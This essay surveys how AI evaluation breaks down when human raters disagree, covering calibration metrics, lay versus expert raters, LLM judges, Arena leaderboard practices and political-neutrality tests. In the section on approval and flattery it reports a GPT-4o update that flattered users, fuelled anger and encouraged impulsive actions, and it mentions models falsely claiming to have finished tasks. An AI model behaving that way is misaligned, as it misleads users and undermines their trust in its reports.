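A weather forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain on 100 days, 60 of them wet, has a calibration error of zero. But a model that predicts the exact split on 100 items where people divide 60/40 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40 when scored against the majority answer, because its top answer is always correct while its confidence is only 60%. A developer would have to make the model 100% confident to bring the error down to zero, and its percentages would then no longer reflect the disagreement among people.

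*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI by using the human vote shares themselves as a model's predictions. This "oracle" had an ECE of 0.25, because the winning answer got 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, matched the majority on only 74% of items but had a better ECE, at 0.14.

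When a large population splits 60/40, ECE against a majority key correctly penalizes 60% confidence as too low, because someone who knows the split should be nearly certain which answer will win a vote. That confidence would be right for predicting what one randomly chosen person will answer. Evaluators who report ECE against a majority key are testing how well the model forecasts the majority label, but readers may take the result as a sign of whether it can identify questions that are open to doubt.

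The score also depends on the number of annotators used to build the key. The table shows how the model that reports 60% on these items scores when the evaluator builds the key from new annotators.

| Annotators per item | How often the model matches the key | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.08 |
| 11 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.38 |

The model is the same in every row, and it describes the population perfectly. Yet an evaluator who paid for more labels to improve the benchmark would conclude that the model was increasingly underconfident. In the last section, mistakes in the answer key made a well-calibrated model look overconfident, so a reported calibration error can mislead in either direction.

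### Comparing a model with the votes on each item

Scoring against one random annotator per item removes the error in the table, but it is a weak test. A model that gave 75% confidence to every item would pass if its top answers won 75% of the votes on average, even if half the items were unanimous and the other half evenly split. Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model with the votes on each item separately, using three measures:

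- *Distribution error* (DistCE) is the share of votes that would have to change for the human split to match the model's probabilities.
- *Entropy error* (EntCE) compares how spread out the two sets of answers are, whichever answers they favour.
- *Ranking score* (RankCS) is the share of items on which the model puts all the answers in the same order of popularity as people do.

If people split 60/30/10 and a model gives 80/15/5, the distribution error is 0.20. The model ranks the answers correctly but puts too much weight on the most popular one. A model that gives 10/30/60 has no entropy error, because its answers are as spread out as people's, but it has a distribution error of 0.50 and the wrong ranking. Distribution error is the strictest of the three measures, since it is zero only when the two distributions match exactly.

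Temperature scaling, a common way to fix a model's calibration, looks very different under these measures. The method uses a single number, the temperature, to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves, so their results are a best case for the method.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Human vote shares |
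|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Average entropy error, ignoring sign | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 62% | 62% | 100% |

By ECE, the adjusted model is nearly perfect and far better than the real votes. Its distance from those votes has hardly changed.

Temperature scaling applies the same adjustment to every item. Baan and colleagues used a temperature of 2, which takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model gives 90/8/2 where people split 50/40/10, this changes its answer to 69/21/10 and cuts the distribution error from 0.40 to 0.19. But if it gives 98/1/1 where people are unanimous, the answer becomes 83/8/8 and the error rises from 0.02 to 0.17. Baan and colleagues saw this trade-off in their data, where the adjusted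 model had fewer very large errors but also fewer items with almost no error.

To see what a good result would look like, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and scored them as if they were a model's predictions. RoBERTa's errors were often much larger than those of the 20 votes, with or without the adjustment. The comparison slightly favours the human sample, because its 20 votes are among the 100 it is scored against, but the gap was far too wide for this overlap to explain.

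As with polls, matching the votes is a sensible target only where the evaluator wants to know what people answer.

### How many people would agree with the decision

A content moderator who knows that 60% of people find a comment toxic still has to either remove it or leave it up. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures how many annotators would agree with each decision a model makes. Its main example is Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million online comments, each rated for toxicity by four to ten people.

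Annotators also contradict themselves. To avoid penalizing a model for that, Gordon and colleagues tried to estimate the label each annotator would give most often if they saw the same comment many times. On comments that just under 60% of annotators called toxic, people who saw the same comment twice changed their answer 29% of the time, which implies that about 18% of answers differed from the person's usual label. Correcting for this turns an observed 60/40 split into roughly 65/35, so most of the disagreement remains.

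They then rescored a popular toxicity model. Its area under the ROC curve, which would be 0.5 for guessing, was 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against individual annotators' stable opinions. A hypothetical model that always gave the majority label would have scored 0.734. It would have matched only 49% of the opinions that a comment was toxic, because the other 51% came from people whom the majority had outvoted.

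The fall in score comes from counting each person's opinion. Allowing for annotators' inconsistency raised the hypothetical model's score from 0.697 against the raw individual labels to 0.734. That figure is uncertain, because another way of estimating inconsistency gave 0.806. Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times. The method moved the scores in the right direction, but only about a third of the way to the scores based on each person's most frequent answer.

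The toxicity model is now old, but a better one would face the same limit, because when annotators split 60/40, no yes-or-no decision can agree with both sides. A model that gives graded scores could score above 0.734, since this measure also rewards ranking a comment that 90% of people find toxic above one that 60% do. On tasks with clearer answers, the same adjustment made much less difference. Always giving the majority label matched 99.7% of stable opinions about which sense of a word a passage used and 91% of those about what a small photograph showed, but only 63% of those about whether an article was credible.

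### Similar scores, opposite mistakes

A score against majority labels also doesn't show which people a model disagrees with. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each comment's dialect judge whether it was sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, and several smaller models fine-tuned on these comments got fairly similar scores.

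GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller models made nearly opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist, and did so less often, but still did, when the prompt included the annotators' definition of sexism. The smaller models missed sexism that was only implied or that took the form of rules for how women should behave. A platform choosing between them could not tell from the scores that it was choosing between removing too many religious comments and leaving up too much sexism.

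All the models made more errors on comments that had divided the annotators. Some of these errors are unavoidable when three votes decide the key, because on a comment that splits the population 60/40, the key will be the less popular answer 35% of the time. Bazaid and Zubiaga also trained models on the vote shares instead of the majority labels. Like temperature scaling, this moved the models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Training a model to predict each annotator separately didn't solve this problem either, and neither approach reliably identified the contested comments.

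The choice of standard can also change a ranking. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, with six annotators per tweet. The team that ranked first against the majority labels ranked between 14th and 16th when the organisers scored teams against the distribution of labels.

### Raters who would accept either answer

So far, each annotator has had one answer in mind. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, look at raters who find more than one answer reasonable. Someone might consider a comment toxic if "toxic" includes sarcasm and harmless if it doesn't. Most rating tasks use forced choice, so this person must pick one answer, and the data look the same as if they had never been in doubt. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, meaning every answer the rater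 considers reasonable.

The difference matters when an evaluator uses human ratings to choose an LLM judge, a language model that replaces human raters. In this invented example, 100 people and two judges rate one comment. Each judge's percentages come from running it many times.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Picks "toxic" in a forced choice | Accepts "toxic" |
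|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Judge A has exactly the same views of the comment as the human raters. But when in doubt, the raters pick "not toxic" and Judge A picks "toxic", so its majority answer differs from theirs and it fails the forced-choice test. Judge B passes because its answers match the raters' exactly. If a platform wants to remove any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, it would remove this one based on the views of the human raters or Judge A, but leave it up based on Judge B's.

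Forced-choice data can't show the mistake, because a crowd in which nobody was in doubt could also have split 40/60, and Judge B would then have been the right choice. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns of doubt fit the same forced-choice results unless the task gives raters a separate option for each possible response set.

Guerdan and colleagues compared eight judges in their toxicity experiment. Mistral Small made the decisions most consistent with people's response sets, but it came seventh when they ranked the judges by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in that ranking, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. In the final version of the paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, they report that the standard method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one their method selects.

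These figures depend on modeled human response sets, because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers varied how often someone who had rejected a label such as "toxic" would also have accepted it, using the range they had measured in the judges. For rating the fluency of summaries, that rate ran from 10% for one judge to 53% for another. The loss is smaller if people are rarely in doubt. Up to a rate of about 20% to 30%, comparing the full distributions of forced choices worked almost as well as using response sets. The experiment therefore shows how badly forced choice can mislead, but estimating the typical error would require collecting real response sets.

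The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If that isn't possible, evaluators can ask for response sets, though these may take raters more effort. Those who already have thousands of forced choices can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample and use it to adjust the rest. In the experiments, a sample of 100 items worked nearly as well as full response sets. Evaluators should also run each judge more than once, because *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) shows that LLM judges can give inconsistent ratings between runs.

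### Telling carelessness from a difference between groups

An evaluator who keeps every label to respect disagreement also keeps the labels of people who clicked at random. The marathon item shows that some disagreement is carelessness. Random clicking would scatter the ratings, so it can't easily explain the second clusters that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found. But most datasets have far too few labels per item to look for such clusters.

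Majority voting removes minority opinions along with careless errors. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement, such as Dawid and Skene's, can rate an honest minority as incompetent. If one group sincerely differs from the majority on 40% of items, even its most careful members will appear to be right only 60% of the time.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a method that uses information about who the annotators are to estimate a separate correct label for each group, along with how often each annotator ignores the item and answers carelessly. An annotator who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group is probably giving that group's view, while one who often disagrees with their own group is probably careless.

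They tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew everyone's true opinion. The data had 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and 500 yes-or-no items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods recovered fewer of the minority's opinions. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its estimates of each annotator's carefulness had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar of the older methods. Raising the share of careless answers from zero to 25% lowered NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's opinions by about four percentage points.

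The simulation suits NUTMEG because both assume that everyone in a group holds the same opinion. Real groups are less uniform, and NUTMEG would tend to treat someone who disagrees with their own group as careless. Also, with five labels per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of the items will have no label from the minority, so NUTMEG can only estimate the minority's opinion from similar items. When the groups agreed on nearly everything, NUTMEG overestimated how often they differed, so an evaluator could report a cultural divide that doesn't exist.

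NUTMEG also requires data on which group each annotator belongs to. Grouping annotators by gender will produce different "correct" labels than grouping them by age or politics, and the evaluator must decide whose views count. Even with the right groups, if most members of a group make the same mistake, NUTMEG will record it as that group's correct answer.

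## Where lay raters and experts reach different verdicts

Annotators' expertise affects an evaluator's budget more than their age, gender or politics. In the study of fiction described below, expert readers earned $75 for judging ten pairs of texts, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. Using lay raters saves money if they reach the same verdicts as experts, but if they don't, the evaluator has to work out whether they missed something or were judging by different criteria.

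### Fiction

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes, most of them still students, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Three AI models, all since superseded, got the same instructions and sample excerpts. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. Both groups chose the better-written passage and, in a separate task with the original text in view, the one closer to the author's style.

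When judging quality, the experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The corresponding odds ratios for AI text were 0.13 and 1.82, where 1 means no preference. These ratios divide the odds that the AI text wins by the odds that the human text wins, which squares the ordinary odds, so 0.13 does not mean the experts preferred human writing eight to one.

The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups now preferred the AI passages. The table shows how often each group chose them, with chance-corrected agreement within the group in brackets.

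| | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | 27% (0.41) | 57% (0.08) |
| Prompted AI, style | 29% (0.58) | 51% (0.10) |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 58% (0.67) | 70% (0.12) |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 74% (0.54) | 80% (0.26) |

The general readers hardly agreed with one another about particular passages, and their slight preference for AI text shows up only over thousands of judgements. Three lay votes per pair would give an evaluator a fairly reliable estimate of how often readers prefer AI text overall, but the winning label on any single pair would be little better than chance. The experts agreed more about quality after fine-tuning, even though their overall split was closer to even, because they saw clear winners among both the human and the AI passages.

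The experts differed from general readers partly because they disliked prose that sounded like AI. A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject the passages with the highest detector scores, while general readers' choices were much less related to the scores. Clichés and two other measured features accounted for about a quarter of this effect, and the rest is unexplained. The experts may also have favoured the kind of writing their own programmes teach, since their fellow writers had produced all the human passages.

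*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports majority verdicts from the 28 experts and 131 lay judges. The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the pairs with prompted AI, but the AI passage in 62.2% of the pairs after fine-tuning. Lay judges preferred AI in both comparisons. The writers, the authors they imitated and the number of pairs match those of the 2025 study, so this appears to be a further analysis of the same experiment and adds little independent confirmation. Majority voting also makes the experts look more united, because individual experts chose the human passage only about 73% of the time.

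Lay judges and experts gave different reasons for their verdicts. Lay judges praised writing that flowed or was easy to follow, while experts wrote longer explanations and discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and the characters' inner lives. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. That complaint would be a mistake when judging how well the imitation matches Wallace's style, but it is a matter of taste when judging quality. Experts don't always apply expert criteria either, as one admitted in an interview afterwards to having looked mainly for readability.

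Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tested whether such differences are systematic. They used five existing datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a model that used 17 measurable features to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer, then recorded how much weight the model gave each feature. When they sorted the readers into two groups by these weights alone, the groups largely matched expertise. The mostly lay group's choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while the mostly expert group's depended more on the range of themes, rhetorical variety and shifts in emotional tone.

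This suggests that lay readers value different things from experts, but the two groups had also read different stories. Business students preferred AI 58% of the time when comparing a small model's stories with those of average writers. Experts preferred it 2% of the time when comparing AI stories with ones from *The New Yorker*. The fiction experiment avoids this problem because both groups judged the same pairs. A publisher who wants to know which passage will please the public should therefore ask general readers, and treat their disagreement with experts as information about the audience.

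### Emotional support

Raters of a supportive message can have their own tastes too, but they can also misread what the message does. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), experts, crowd workers and language models rated 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The raters used 21 questions, such as whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more.

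The three experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58, on a scale that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, and the crowd's was 0.33. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The experts read the reply "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissive, because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's feelings, encouraged them to elaborate or showed understanding.

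Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give people credit for good intentions. An hour's training did not bring one group of workers up to the experts' level. In another dataset, averaging the ratings of about three workers per conversation did not reach that level either.

In one dataset, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of the questions, their median agreement was 0.33 with the crowd and 0.11 with the experts. An evaluator who wants to know whether a reply made someone feel understood would do better to use the crowd's ratings than the experts', and better still to ask the recipient. Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and crowd workers may agree more on this measure because both rate generously.

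A recipient may like a reply and still miss something important in it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied replies that endorse a user's version of events, for instance by agreeing that a friend acted out of malice. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts as a friend, as a therapist and with no assigned role. The friend's replies endorsed more and offered fewer alternative interpretations than the replies with no role, while the therapist's did the opposite. Yet 94 US adults who rated a sample found all three versions about equally helpful, with averages from 2.73 to 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. When lay raters were asked to look for endorsement, with about three judging each item, the majority noticed only 18 of the 30 instances that both clinically trained raters had marked.

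With so few instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, and the trained raters' agreement on endorsement was only 0.40. The friend and therapist versions differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation, so similar helpfulness ratings aren't very surprising. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since some users have been treated badly. The study shows that a helpfulness score is a poor way to detect endorsement, but it did not measure whether endorsement harms anyone.

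### Which humans a model has beaten

In the empathy study, a language model agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd did. The crowd had little or no training, so calling the model "better than human" could mislead.

Crowd ratings once suggested that some machine translation systems had caught up with human translators. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in leading systems' output from a 2020 competition, with the whole document in view. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations and ranked the systems differently from the crowd. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals' judgments better than the crowd workers did. The errors left in a fluent translation are often errors of meaning, and a rater may need to know both languages and read the surrounding text to see them. The systems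 tested are long outdated, so the result isn't evidence about machine translation today.

In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Jerry Wei and colleagues described SAFE, a system that splits a long answer into separate claims and has a language model check each one with Google searches. SAFE agreed with crowd annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE on 76 and the annotators on 19. In the first version of the paper, they called this superhuman performance.

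SAFE was right on at most about 93% of the claims and the annotators on at most 77%. These limits assume that every label on which the two agreed was correct. The annotators worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web, so some of SAFE's advantage may come from better access to evidence.

To support a claim of "better than human", an evaluator should say who the humans were and what they could consult, and should score an individual expert in the same way as the model. Breaking the average down by category also helps. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared labels that people and language models had given to texts. The expert did not know which were which, and overall was equally likely to prefer either. But for the theme "Inquiry and Deep Questions", the expert endorsed 65% of the models' labels and 23% of the human ones. For "Tiered Scaffolding",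 a teaching technique, the figures were 27% and 86%. A researcher who replaced the human coders with models because of the average would get much worse labels for "Tiered Scaffolding".

### Votes on chat leaderboards

The best-known chatbot ranking relies on whoever visits the site. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores *R*. On the usual scale,

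$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51%.

Voters tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers. *Does Style Matter?* (2024) added differences in length and formatting to Arena's scoring formula, so that a model's score reflected how it would do against an opponent with the same style. Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it also removes credit a model earned by giving a fuller answer.

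Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Random votes would produce about the same rate of disagreement if one answer in each pair had to win. Taken at face value, the result means that the votes contain no information about quality as Surge defines it. That is a strong claim, and Surge has a commercial interest in it. Many of the disagreements could also come from pairs in which the two answers were close in quality.

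When LLM judges disagree with voters, the difference may reflect the judges' own biases as well as the voters' mistakes. *DSArena* (2026) compared users' votes on data-science agents with the verdicts of three LLM judges on the same 500 pairs, and the resulting rankings were only loosely related. In one comparison, all three judges rejected the report that the user had preferred. Two cited the other report's sounder statistics, although the user's choice had better charts. But the judges also chose the agent that had produced more files about 72% of the time, compared with 65% for users, so the amount of visible work may have influenced them more.

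Developers can also influence their position on a leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million Arena comparisons. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. As a test, they also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

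Arena replied that this difference was within the margin of error of about ±21 points. That is correct, but a developer who picks the highest of many scores benefits from this kind of error. A margin of ±21 implies a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high by chance. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and points out that it disappears as new votes come in. It also promised to mark scores as provisional after heavy private testing, until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

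New votes don't remove the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ. Private testing shows a developer which variant voters like best, and Arena defends this as a way to find the best model. It also lets the developer fit a model to voters' tastes, including a preference for longer answers. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that Arena's first reply skipped the main point, which was that a company could submit dozens of models and publish only the winner.

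Access to Arena data may help in the same way. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of it, and the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena rightly objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra data would have swayed human voters.

Arena was valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Arena sells detailed evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers. Its competitor Yupp closed in March 2026 despite attracting more than 1.3 million users, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

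In October, Arena also added a ranking for alignment, which covers whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary version. Ordinary votes would be a weak basis for this ranking, because a user who believes a false claim of success has no reason to vote against the model that made it.

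### When approval rewards flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, within days of its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so they are a likely but unproven contributor.

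The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. The results were good, as one would expect from a model that had learned to please users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and the company had no test for it. OpenAI followed the users' verdict and later called this the wrong decision.

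User approval accurately measured what people liked in the short term. An evaluator who has already trained a model on user approval needs another standard to find out what the training did.

### Lay groups as fact-checkers

Crowds have done well on some tasks that seem to require experts. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), by Jennifer Allen and colleagues, compared lay and professional ratings of 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk rated the articles' accuracy from the headlines and opening sentences. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

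Political balance helps because partisans on opposite sides tend to make opposite mistakes, which cancel out in an average. The result is impressive for people who did no research, but the comparison slightly overstates how well they did. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.62 on average. Averaging three of them removes some of their individual errors, so a fourth fact-checker of the same quality would correlate with that average at about 0.72. A lay group that correlates with it at 0.62 is therefore slightly less accurate than a professional.

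In *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), William Godel and colleagues had ordinary people and professional fact-checkers evaluate 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. They collected 12,883 lay evaluations, but neither simple voting rules nor machine-learning models trained on these evaluations identified false stories as well as the professionals did. Both methods worked best when the researchers used only evaluations from people with high political knowledge, which undermines the idea that any representative group is good enough.

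The two studies tested different tasks. A group can rank articles roughly by accuracy, as Allen and colleagues required, and still make many mistakes when picking out the false ones. New stories are also harder to judge because other outlets have had little time to confirm or correct them. Lay ratings are therefore a reasonable way to decide which of a model's claims to check first, but the evidence for using them as an answer key is weaker, especially for claims about recent events.

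### When lay raters are enough

Lay raters are the right choice when the question is about their own reactions, provided that they resemble the people who will use the model. For other questions, the most important factor is whether they have the information they need to answer. The Mechanical Turk workers who picked the sense of "president" in 2008 could read the whole passage and already knew the word. A rater who sees only a fluent translation can't tell that it has left out a clause.

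Agreement between lay raters and experts can change as models improve. Lay raters easily spot garbled sentences, so developers fix those first, and the remaining errors are harder to see. A crowd that matched the experts on earlier models therefore needs to be checked again when the models change.

A pilot study can show whether more lay raters would help. Suppose one lay rating has a correlation of *r* with the expert rating, and two lay ratings of the same item have a correlation of *c* with each other. The average of *k* lay ratings then has a correlation with the expert rating of

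$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

which approaches *r*/√*c* as the group grows. If *r* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2, ten raters reach 0.57 and a very large group would reach 0.67. If *c* is 0.6, ten raters reach only 0.38 and no group can get past 0.39. Lay raters who agree that much with one another but not with the experts share either a mistake or a different standard.

The formula gives a fairly encouraging result for the study of emotional support. Lay raters' agreement with one another on endorsement was only 0.08, while the average of about three of them had an agreement of 0.41 with the trained raters. If we treat these figures as correlations, the average of a very large lay group could reach about 0.9 with the trained raters. This estimate is rough, because the agreement among lay raters could plausibly be 0.19, which would lower the limit to 0.64. But it suggests that much of the problem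 was noise, which more raters would reduce. Because the lay raters missed endorsement more often than they saw it where there was none, the evaluator might also need to flag a reply even when fewer than half of them notice it.

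## Public perception as a measure of political neutrality

If lay raters can judge their own reactions well, they may also be good judges of political neutrality. An answer about gun control can't be checked against a correct position, but people on both sides can say whether it seems slanted or whether they approve of it. Two large studies use such judgements as a reference standard, and a US government rule has given AI companies a commercial reason to care about the results.

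### The federal requirement

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, tells agencies how to carry out the order and sets out its two principles for the language models they buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and that developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

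Agencies had to write these principles into new contracts and update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. They can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May on applying the memo to its own purchases. In June, the General Services Administration, which manages contracts for much of the government, proposed a stricter clause. Contractors would have to "ensure" compliance, whereas an earlier draft required only commercial efforts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The government could also test models without warning, using benchmarks that it would reveal only if it took action against the contractor.

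The memo doesn't define a neutral score. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of their own bias tests, and Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticises the memo for allowing this self-evaluation. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, observes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias. A test of a model's answers could also reveal a slant without showing that the developer broke the ban on intentional bias, because a model can pick up a slant from its training data without anyone intending it.

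OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each developed tests of political bias. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, object that the companies disclose little about their methods, consider only the American left–right divide and don't ask people to rate the answers. They also say the companies never rigorously define "bias" or "neutral".

### Where to put the neutral point

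To say that a model leans left, an evaluator needs a point for it to be left of. The table lists five candidates.

| Neutral point | What the evaluator measures | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a political test | The model's average score on a questionnaire | The authors chose questions that put the centre in the right place |
| The public's average opinion | The distance between the model's answers and a poll | The most typical opinion is a neutral one |
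| No perceived slant | Which party readers think an answer favours | Readers can recognise slant and don't confuse it with unwelcome facts |
| Balanced approval | How far people on each side approve of an answer | The evaluator has picked the right sides, and they deserve equal weight |
| Party positions | The distance between the model's answers and each party's policies | The parties cover the range of reasonable views |

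An answer can do well by one of these standards and poorly by another. Suppose 70% of the public and every major party support a policy. An answer favouring it would be close to both public opinion and the parties' positions. The 30% who oppose the policy would probably call the answer slanted, and an evaluator using balanced approval would give their objections as much weight as the majority's support.

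Political tests and polls are the hardest standards to defend as neutral. Stray and colleagues point out that studies using them don't argue that the centre of a test or the public's split of opinion is neutral. OpinionQA, for instance, measures how closely a model represents the public. A test's centre also depends on its questions. Adding questions on which a model leans right would move its average to the right, even though the model had not changed.

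A model can also score in the middle while holding strong opinions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the question of whether a model with such a score is consistently centrist or holds views that cancel out. A model that took the left's side on abortion and the right's on deportation could average zero but would give a one-sided answer on either subject.

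### Perceived slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) let the public decide what counts as slanted. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies, and 10,007 Americans judged the answers. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the respondents compared the answers head to head, without seeing the models' names, and made 180,126 judgements.

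Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Respondents perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, which was the weakest. Models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second-strongest perceived slant, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers.

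Republicans and Democrats both saw a left slant, which is the best evidence that respondents were reacting to the text. People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This effect could explain why Republicans saw a left slant, but it would have led Democrats to see a right slant.

Respondents' expectations may still have influenced their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models after reading a page that described its abilities accurately, oversold them or undersold them. The description affected people's ratings even after they had used the model. Hiding the models' names removes expectations about particular companies, but respondents may also believe that AI in general leans left.

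In one example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty because it denies people a second chance. Respondents saw the answer, which left out victims' families and the question of whether executions deter crime, as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less biased and of higher quality. With that instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus.

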